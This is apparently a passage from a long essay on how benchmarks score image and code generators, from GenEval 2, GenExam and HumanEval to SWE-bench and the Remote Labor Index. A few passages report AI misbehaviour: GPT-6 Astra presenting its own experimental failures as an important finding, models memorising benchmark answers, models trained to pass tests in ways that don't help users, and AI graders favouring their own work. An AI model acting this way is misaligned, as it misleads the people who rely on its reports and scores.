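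The version meant to measure whole pictures uses a geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average but still lenient. A picture with nine atoms at 0.99 and one at 0.1 would score 0.79, whereas a strict examiner would fail it. Nano Banana scored 44.6 by this method and 31.0 when people judged each picture all-or-nothing. The automatic score may therefore make a model look better than the human test would, which is the reverse of the original GenEval's error.

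Some of the new prompts are also already too easy. *CAST* (2026) reports that the open-weight model FLUX.2 dev scored at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800.

### Marking pictures like an exam

GenEval 2 tests whether a model can combine familiar things in odd ways. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can draw what a student might have to draw in a college exam. Its 1,000 tasks cover ten subjects, including chemistry, geography and music, and their prompts average 75 words. A task might require the structure of a molecule or a diagram with correctly placed labels.

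Each task has its own marking scheme, averaging about seven questions, such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" GPT-5 answers these questions about the generated picture, using a correct picture for reference, then grades its spelling, readability and logical consistency. The relaxed score gives partial credit. The strict score counts only pictures that are right on every point, because a single misplaced atom makes a chemical diagram wrong.

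The table gives both scores for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested at launch in September 2025, followed by GPT Image 2 in April 2026.

| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 12.1 | 62.6 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 7.2 | 53.0 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 6.9 | 53.4 |
| Nano Banana | 3.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| GPT Image 2 | 74.6 | 93.8 |

Nano Banana's pictures are more than half right when scored with partial credit, but almost all of them fail under strict scoring, which gives none. The choice of score also changes the models' ranking, since Nano Banana beats Imagen 4 Ultra with partial credit and loses to it under strict scoring. From GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 2, the partial-credit score rose by half while the strict score rose sixfold. Only the older scores support the claim that image models can't draw accurate diagrams.

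To check the marking, five experts rated 250 of GPT Image 1's pictures. Their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the relaxed score. The correlation was only 0.16 with a score that uses CLIP to compare the whole picture with the whole prompt, so general resemblance to the prompt is a poor measure of whether a diagram is correct.

As scores on GenExam rose, researchers wrote harder tests. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents 801 prompts chosen because they are difficult for the best models. They include prompts for 23 dice that add up to 131 and for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture must first pass easy questions, such as whether there are many dice, and scores zero if it fails any. It earns the strict score only if it also passes every hard question.

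Checking these pictures is difficult for machines too. On 117 of the hard questions, a model that looked at the picture unaided agreed with people only 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when software first drew boxes or lines on the relevant objects and checked that they were in the right place. With this process, the judging model makes an average of 59.5 readings per picture, so a strict check can be far more elaborate than running a few unit tests. When the judge can't locate the objects, the researchers leave the task out of the score. This happens more often with weaker models, so their scores may be too high.

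Nano Banana Pro had the best strict score of any image model, at 23.9%, while the newer GPT Image 2.5 got 14.9%. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT Image 2.5's score rose to 33.0%. Its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on tasks that require working something out, like the dice, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on tasks about space and perspective. Much of the apparently bad drawing on this test therefore comes from failing to work out what to draw.

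The language model GPT-6 Astra, which drew the scenes by writing code, had a strict accuracy score of 40.5%, higher than any of the image models. But when GPT-4.1 judged appearance, it gave GPT-6 Astra's pictures 4.61 out of 10 and GPT Image 2.5's pictures 5.51.

### One model under several tests

Researchers have run all of these tests except FID on Nano Banana. The arena and GenOlympiad results are from autumn 2026, and the others are from 2025.

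| Test | What counts as success | Nano Banana's result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference arena | People prefer its picture to another model's | 54th of 165 models |
| GenEval, detector | Software finds what a simple prompt asked for | 75.4% |
| GenEval, people | The picture matches a simple prompt | 93.1% |
| GenEval 2, people | Every part of a complicated prompt is right | 31.0% |
| GenExam, relaxed | Partial credit for an exam drawing | 55.9 out of 100 |
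| GenExam, strict | The whole exam drawing is right | 3.9% |
| GenOlympiad, strict | Every hard requirement is right | 5.5% |

Strictness explains only part of this range. People also gave all-or-nothing marks on the simple GenEval prompts, and Nano Banana passed 93.1% of them. The difference between that result and 3.9% comes from harder tasks as well as stricter marking. GPT Image 2 is a clearer example, with strict scores of 74.6% on GenExam and 10.2% on GenOlympiad. The marking is similar, but the GenOlympiad researchers picked prompts that the best models tend to fail.

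Lenient ratings leave less room for differences between newer models' scores. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10 out of 10 and Nano Banana Pro 8.63. But Nano Banana Pro's strict score on GenOlympiad is more than twice GPT Image 2's. Someone reading only the annotators' ratings would conclude that both models had little room left to improve and that GPT Image 2 was slightly better.

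The votes contain some information about accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that their relaxed scores correlated strongly with the ratings in three preference arenas, with Nano Banana Pro as an exception. Some of that agreement may come from comparing very weak models with very strong ones, which almost any test can tell apart. The agreement is less helpful for choosing between two good models.

### How much accuracy picture users need

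The strictest scores may seem irrelevant to ordinary users. Hardly anyone needs 23 dice that add up to 131, and someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not care whether it contains seven flamingos or eight. Hu and colleagues say that their scores don't represent performance on easy prompts.

But other users, including many businesses, do need accuracy. *BizGenEval* (2026) tests models on five kinds of commercial content, with an easy and a hard set of checks. Nano Banana Pro scored 93.7 on the easy set and 76.7 on the hard one, while GPT Image 1.5 scored 81.6 and 35.9. In September 2026, the two models were almost level on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1100 and 1105. That leaderboard is based on popular vote, and a business using it to choose between them would not have seen the difference in accuracy.

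The gap was also large on GenExam, where Wang and colleagues later measured strict scores of 70.2% for Nano Banana Pro and 42.5% for GPT Image 1.5. GPT Image 1.5 was therefore less accurate on two different tests, a weakness that voters either didn't notice or didn't mind. Their votes show which pictures they liked, but are weak evidence of how accurately a model draws charts, labels and diagrams.

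How capable a model seems therefore depends on what its users request. If nine in ten of a person's requests resembled GenEval's simple prompts and the rest resembled GenExam's, Nano Banana would have fully met about 84% of them. For a textbook illustrator whose requests were split evenly between the two kinds, it would have produced a fully correct picture just under half the time.

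## How code benchmarks change the score

Researchers once scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a correct program written by a person. This method had much the same weakness as FID, because a close resemblance earned a high score whether or not the program worked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running the programs instead. They also introduced OpenAI's Codex model, a modified version of which powered GitHub Copilot.

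### From matching text to running tests

The usual score was BLEU, which researchers had developed for machine translation. It counts the words and short runs of words that a text shares with a reference. Two good programs for the same task may share very few words, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which usually share many.

A function that returns the larger of two numbers might have the reference solution `return a if a > b else b`. The faulty program `return a if a < b else b` returns the smaller number, yet it shares seven of its eight symbols and five of its seven adjacent pairs with the reference. The program `return max(a, b)` is correct but shares only three of its seven symbols and none of its adjacent pairs, so BLEU, which measures this kind of overlap, would score the faulty program higher.

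Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Codex's output. They plotted BLEU scores for working and broken programs on four randomly chosen problems, and the two groups overlapped so much that broken programs often scored higher than working ones. A model could therefore have improved its BLEU score without writing more working programs. The researchers also pointed out that programmers usually rely on tests to decide whether to accept new code.

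The HumanEval benchmark has 164 short problems, each with a written description and unit tests, averaging 7.7 tests per problem. The problems are handwritten because Codex had learned from 54 million public software projects, which already contained answers to many published problems. More than ten of those projects had solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

Running an untrusted program is also riskier than looking at an image, because the program might delete files or attack other computers. The team had to build an isolated environment where the programs Codex wrote could do no harm. This makes an execution check harder to set up, but not much harder to run each time.

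GPT-3 solved none of the problems, and Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem. Codex-S, a version trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7%. These scores are outdated now that coding agents handle much larger tasks from real projects, but they describe the generation of models that people were judging in 2022.

### How to compute pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

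pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random all fail. If two of ten programs pass, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A simpler method would take the 20% success rate and calculate 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. That method underestimates pass@*k* on average, although the error is small when *n* is much larger than *k*.

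The value of *k* matters most on hard problems. Chen and colleagues give three examples, which Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. With one attempt at each, it would solve 36% of them on average. With a hundred attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve the first two and have a 39% chance of solving the third, raising the average to 80%.

The researchers also adjusted the temperature, which controls how much a model's attempts vary, to suit the number of attempts, *k*. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since variety helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. A published pass@100 score may therefore come from a setting that would do worse on the first try.

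A Copilot user in 2022 usually saw only one or a few suggestions and had no tests for the code they were about to write. Pass@1 matches that experience more closely, and Chen and colleagues noted that an autocomplete tool can't use tests to choose its suggestions when no tests exist.

### Adding tests without changing the programs

Seven or eight tests leave a lot of room for false acceptance. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured the effect by building HumanEval+, which has the same problems but an average of 764 tests for each. (They counted 9.6 per problem in the original.)

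One problem requires a function that finds the items two lists have in common and returns them in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the items but then converted them into a set, a collection that doesn't keep its contents in order. The program passed all the original tests but failed a new one in which both lists contained 6, 8 and 1.

Writing 764 tests by hand for each problem would have taken too long, so Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the correct solution and had it suggest difficult inputs. Software then produced many variations of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. To check a model's code, the researchers ran it and the correct solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs, so nobody had to work out the right outputs themselves.

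Across 26 models, the longer tests lowered pass@k by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on *k*, and changed the ranking. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, both freely downloadable models, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but scored higher on the new ones. The lenient original tests had hidden this difference, much as curation hid differences between image generators in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues.

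Most of the added tests were redundant. The researchers picked out a smaller set, averaging 16 per problem, that caught nearly as many faulty programs. One method was to plant small bugs in the correct solution, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and keep the tests that detected them. Programmers can also use planted bugs to estimate how often code with similar faults passes a given test suite. Deng's altered photographs served a similar purpose for people checking pictures.

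Liu and colleagues also found errors that could unfairly lower a model's score. Some descriptions didn't specify which inputs a program had to handle, so a model could make a reasonable choice and still fail. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

### What repeated attempts gain

Making many attempts helps only if there is a way to pick out a good one. Chen and colleagues had Codex-S write 100 programs for each problem. It solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to choose a program, but only 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability.

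*Large Language Monkeys* extended this to up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, an exact check compares each final answer with the answer key. Without a key, the researchers tried choosing the most common answer or using a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an answer is. The table shows the result for the one of these methods that gained most from the extra attempts.

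| Model and benchmark | Attempts | Solved when an exact check chooses | Solved when another method chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval | 100 | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

With a hundred times as many attempts, the model produced at least one right answer to nearly every mathematics problem, but when it had to choose an answer by voting, without the answer key, its score rose by less than one percentage point. Voting is even less useful for programs, because two working programs seldom match word for word. Stroebl and colleagues note that voting has limited use when answers aren't discrete.

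The researchers also tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 problems that users and developers had reported in public software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a fairly cheap model, solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts at each problem cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt at each cost $51 in total and solved 26.7%.

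The share of problems solved, *c*, often follows a curve of the form

*c* ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the task. A curve through DeepSeek's results for 1 and 250 attempts has *a* ≈ −1.84 and *b* ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, not far from the measured 29.6%. If the curve continued to hold, the model would need about 24,000 attempts to solve 80%.

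These gains are hard to get in practice, because the same tests were used to choose the winner and to grade it. In SWE-bench, those tests come from the human programmer who fixed the problem, so someone with a newly reported bug doesn't have them. Checking 250 candidate fixes would take that person about 37 hours at nine minutes each, the time students took in the study by Wen and colleagues.

An exact check is also less useful when a model can easily pass it by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got 0.27% of MATH answers right with one attempt, but with 10,000 attempts it got at least one right answer on 57% of the problems. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since an answer can be just a small number. No Pythia model solved any of a set of programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, but a working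 program is also much harder to write by accident.

### What project maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known test of coding agents, is an attempt to clean up the original SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers helped select the benchmark's 500 problems, with three people reviewing each. An agent receives a software project and a description of something wrong with it, then edits the code. Its patch (the set of edits) passes if the tests for the repair succeed and the rest of the project still works.

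Real projects require more than passing these tests. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would at work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers came from three of the twelve projects in the benchmark. The agents that wrote the patches ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025.

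The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and 23% satisfied a maintainer, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. The tests passed about 36% of the bad attempts, compared with the 10% assumed in the earlier example.

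But "bad" has a broader meaning here. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were clear false acceptances by the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, the same kind of fault Karpathy complains about in code that works but is "gross." Among the Claude models, code quality made up a larger share of the remaining problems in later models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on quality too. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

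METR doesn't interpret the results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer criticizes it. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the gap may be different for agents of late 2026.

Other features of the study could have moved the result either way. The maintainers lacked the automatic tools that normally help them review a patch, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The 68% figure means that expert reviewers, unlike the perfect reviewer in the earlier example, can reject good work. The maintainers considered about 85% of the human patches at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of their rejections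 may have been over details.

The test scores also rose faster than acceptance, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence that the gap is growing. With only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

A patch that passes its tests can still need a lot of work to fit the project. This may help explain why experienced developers were slower with AI in early 2025, even though agents were already doing well on benchmarks.

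### Tests that reject correct fixes

While METR was studying bad patches that passed, OpenAI was checking SWE-bench Verified for the opposite error, in which good patches fail. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported.

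The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of how the programmer had written the fix. For example, one fix to a tool that draws diagrams of code added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests tried to load that function, but the problem description never mentioned it, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail.

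In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. In one task, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, but that is still 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If no correct patch could pass any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

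METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. The two results can be reconciled, because METR's sample came from only three projects and is small enough that the true rate could be as high as 19%, while OpenAI chose problems that were likely to have faulty tests. A maintainer would also reject a patch that failed an unfair test if it was wrong for some other reason.

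OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models over as many as 15 turns to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 described the exact fix for one problem from a short excerpt of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its solution from only the problem's ID.

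Remembering details of the software can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an option named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's later release notes. A leaked answer can therefore offset the effect of a faulty test on the score, but the resulting pass isn't evidence of programming skill.

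OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

This time the faults included tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. AI agents doing a similar review, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%. The agents and humans largely agreed about which kinds of fault were present, but the agents were less likely to call a task broken.

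A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so if about 219 are broken, it must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones. Some would have tests that checked too little, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases from good programming.

### Grading whole tasks by hand

Epoch AI has tried to avoid these problems by giving models tasks from its staff's work and grading the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

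*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements. However, Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The points a model earns may also be the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little space for their output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

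The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch had dropped an easier chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The reported scores therefore leave out some work that AI can already do.

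A newer round compared models with nearly equal benchmark scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly as high. When Hong graded the two models' work by hand in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead.

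The 17 points don't measure a difference in programming, since most of the work wasn't code. A combined index can also hide differences between subjects. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 overall and Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone it gave GPT-6 Astra 164 and Fable 5.1 167. Part of the gap in hand grading could come from the kinds of work the tasks include.

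Hand grading has its own weaknesses. A dozen or so tasks from one employer are a small sample, and another organization might want a different kind of chart. Hand grading also takes people far longer than running a benchmark. AI graders would save time, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would probably have missed some of the faults the human graders caught.

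### When tests overstate ability and when they understate it

Tests overstate a model's ability when they don't check something the user needs. In 2021, HumanEval tested programs on only a handful of simple inputs, so some passed that failed on slightly harder ones. In 2025, SWE-bench Verified still overstated ability, but its tests more often failed to check whether code was readable and followed the project's conventions. Adding test inputs, as Liu and colleagues did, fixes the first problem but does little for the second. Scores are also too high when a model has memorized the answers, when it gets many attempts and the grading tests are used to pick the best one, or when training has taught it to pass the tests in ways that don't help the user.

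Tests understate ability when they require something the user never requested, or when the agent works under conditions that nobody would choose. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave the models it was testing on SWE-bench Verified better tools and more room to work, and the same models scored significantly higher. A benchmark that allows only one submission also gives no credit to an agent that could have corrected its patch after one comment from a maintainer.

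The two errors are unlikely to cancel out, because their sizes change as models improve. A weak model fails most problems because its code is wrong, so unfair tests hardly affect its score, but it produces many faulty programs that might pass anyway. A strong model solves nearly every problem that has a fair test. At a score of 80.9%, only about 96 problems on SWE-bench Verified remain unsolved, and as many as 82 of those could have faulty tests. Its failures are then very weak evidence of its limits, and some of the patches that pass are still ones a maintainer would send back.

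For the models of 2022, HumanEval would have overrated code and FID would have underrated diffusion models, so both errors would have made code look stronger relative to images. The popular impression was that models were stronger on images, so the published scores probably didn't cause it.

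## Comparing images and code by one standard

A model that passes 80% of a set of programming problems and 40% of a set of drawing prompts isn't necessarily better at programming, because the drawing prompts may be harder or marked more strictly. To compare the two skills, researchers have to keep part of the test the same, such as the task or the marking standard. Some ask for the same picture from an image model and from a language model that writes code to draw it. Others judge both design and software projects as a client would, or score the same work in two ways.

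### The same figure as pixels and as code

A language model can make a picture by writing a program that specifies where each line and label goes, and ordinary software then draws the picture from that program. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with image models on about 1,400 descriptions of scientific figures. The language models planned each figure's content, layout and labels before writing the code.

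Each description came with short questions that a reader should be able to answer from a correct figure. The researchers discarded any question that a model could reliably answer without seeing a picture. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to answer the remaining questions from each generated figure, and a figure passed only if every answer was right. Gemini also scored the figures from 0 to 2 on several qualities.

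| System | Method | Figures that passed | Correctness | Readability | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Pixels | 73.4% | 1.59 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Code | 77.9% | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Qwen-Image | Pixels | 38.9% | 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 | Code | 56.4% | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.29 |

The Gemini pair is the fairest comparison because Nano Banana Pro and Gemini 3 Pro share the same underlying model. The code version scores 4.5 points higher on the strict test, while the pixel version is slightly more readable and more detailed. Lin and colleagues attribute the much larger gap between the two Qwen systems to the use of code. But another possible reason is that freely available image models may lag further behind the best image models than freely available language models do behind the best language models.

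One prompt was for a graph of *y* = *x* ln *x*. This curve crosses the horizontal axis at *x* = 1 and reaches its lowest point, about −0.37, at *x* ≈ 0.37. Nano Banana Pro drew a smooth, plausible curve with the crossing and the low point in the wrong places. A program that calculates each point places both correctly. When the subject was a hand pulling a spring, however, the image model drew a textured scene and the code produced a flat schematic.

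The size of code's lead is uncertain. In a breakdown by subject, Gemini 3 Pro led Nano Banana Pro by 2 points in biology, 13 in physics and about 7 on average. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate in every subject is below its overall rate of 77.9%, so the breakdown can't cover the same figures as the overall result. Gemini 3 Flash also helped write the questions it later answered, and it was one of the systems tested. This overlap matters less when comparing two Gemini systems. Ten people with scientific training also ranked a subset of the systems in much the same order.

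Image models have also been catching up on this kind of work. In *Factuality Matters*, Zhuo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested them on charts, tables and diagrams that the researchers had rendered from code. The paper concludes that even the best models get only about half the details right, but in its own results the newer Nano Banana 2.0 scored 92.0%, up from 48.5% for the original Nano Banana. The automatic judge makes mistakes, so even the reference pictures score just over 95%, and the newer model came within a few points of that. The score gives partial credit over about 22 questions per picture, so many of the pictures could still contain an error.

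### Editing an existing picture

People often need to change an existing chart or diagram. In *Pixels or Code?*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave image editors and code-writing systems the same 1,573 tasks, each with one picture and one instruction. In one example, a dashboard shows measurements of 42, 74, 86 and 95 and reports two alerts, because two measurements are above the threshold of 80. The instruction is to raise the threshold to 90. A correct edit also has to change the status of the 86 from warning to normal and reduce the alert count to one.

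An image editor can work directly on the picture, but a code-writing system doesn't receive the original program, so it has to reconstruct the whole picture in code before changing it. For four of the ten systems, the table shows the share of requirements each one met, counting missing or unusable output as zero.

| System | Method | Requested changes | Implied changes | Content preserved | Visual quality (1 to 5) | Average time |
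|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Pixels | 73.0% | 52.7% | 91.6% | 4.47 | 2.6 minutes |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Pixels | 75.6% | 62.2% | 89.0% | 4.20 | 3.8 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code | 80.6% | 66.4% | 92.5% | 4.06 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Code, as an agent | 82.5% | 69.8% | 95.7% | 4.43 | 13.5 minutes |

Writing code gave more accurate results, while generating pixels was faster and usually gave better-looking ones. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, nearly closed the gap in appearance, probably because the agent could render a draft, look at it and revise the code. Part of the gap in accuracy arose because Seedream failed to deliver a picture in some tasks. Among the outputs that the judge could score, Seedream made 66.1% of the implied changes and GPT-5.6 Sol working without tools made 68.3%.

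Guo and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for 316 of the tasks to state the implied changes. On those changes, GPT Image 2's score rose from 55.1% to 86.8%, and the score of DeepSeek-Flash, which writes code, rose from 65.2% to 88.6%. The gap shrank from about 10 points to 2, so most of the code system's advantage came from working out what else had to change, and very little from drawing it more accurately. GPT Image 2.5's improvement on the dice tasks after a language model rewrote the prompts suggests the same.

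With the full instructions, GPT Image 2 also preserved 92.8% of the original content, compared with 82.1% for DeepSeek-Flash, which had to redraw everything and got some of it wrong. In a separate test with the ordinary instructions, DeepSeek-Flash preserved 95.9% when it had the code that produced the picture. So the better method depends partly on whether the user still has that code.

The test probably favors code. Every picture began as a program, so the tasks include nothing that code can't draw. Qwen3.5 judged the results and had also written the programs behind the original and reference pictures, while an earlier DeepSeek model had written the instructions. The software around a model can matter more than the choice between pixels and code. GLM-5.3-Flash finished 65.6% of the tasks within half an hour when it ran in Codex, but only 4.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

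### Willison's kākāpō poster

*VCG-Bench* (2026) argues that diagrams should stay in an editable code format because image models do not reliably preserve their structure. Willison gives a practical example in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (November 2026). Willison asked Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style poster promoting the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot. The model wrote the poster as an SVG file, which describes a picture as shapes and lettering.

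After seeing the first version, Willison asked for a more realistic bird, especially the face, then sent screenshots of three places where the text needed fixing, including a label that didn't fit inside its rounded box. He was working in Google's AI Studio, which doesn't display SVG files, so the model couldn't see these mistakes. A person could spot the overflowing text at a glance, but an execution check would have passed it because the file was still valid SVG.

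The poster's facts needed a different kind of checking. It listed 325 living kākāpō, up from 51, and several other figures that the model had found by searching the web. Willison checked the numbers and found them all correct.

He prefers code mainly because he can edit every part of the result. He can retype a heading in the file or move a shape in a drawing program, but an image model's picture is flat, so he can only describe the change he wants. Code also uses real fonts, while image models draw each letter as a shape, which can leave glitches visible when he zooms in.

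Willison writes that dedicated image models "still have their place" for photorealistic pictures, though he doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a poster has relatively few shapes, while fur, skin and natural light are much harder to describe in code. His evidence is a single poster by someone who has long been fond of SVG, and he didn't ask an image model to make the same one. But he had previously believed that Anthropic needed an image model to serve customers with design problems, and he changed his mind after seeing Claude produce attractive presentations and websites by writing code.

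### One client for many kinds of work

These comparisons test two ways of making pictures, so they can't show how pictures compare with software in general. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead applies one standard to many kinds of freelance work. Its 240 projects include animations, product designs, building plans, games and data dashboards. Each has a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

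Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. They spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison. An advertisement therefore gets much the same scrutiny as a web game, and far more than the few seconds people often give a generated picture.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Most of the successes across all agents were in creative work, especially audio and images such as logos and advertisements. Agents also did well at writing reports, collecting data and coding interactive charts. Some of the web games they built worked but had graphics below professional standards, so part of the apparent weakness in software was due to poor artwork.

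This seems to give some support to the 2022 view that AI was better at pictures, but Mazeika and colleagues don't give success rates by type of project. Design, video and 3D modeling make up much of the index, so pictures could account for most of the successes even if agents were no better at them. The researchers also left out back-end, desktop and mobile development, partly because evaluators couldn't easily view the results in a web browser. That removed much of the software that is hardest to judge by looking. An evaluator who spends 11 minutes on a project could still miss hidden faults in the web projects that remain.

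The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they could have agreed about that often by chance. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Better evidence comes from the researchers' own audits, in which they rechecked every success and found no wrongly rejected work in 50 randomly chosen comparisons.

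Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 4.2% for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Fable 5.2 would satisfy the client on about 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic gives a single score for all types of work, so the improvement could be larger in design, in software or in neither.

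The newer models were also tested with more resources. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes an original computing limit of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It also gave the agents more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticize each draft. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must be due to these changes, though nobody has measured how much.

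One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator who judged only the picture would have been impressed, because the problem was visible only in the 3D file.

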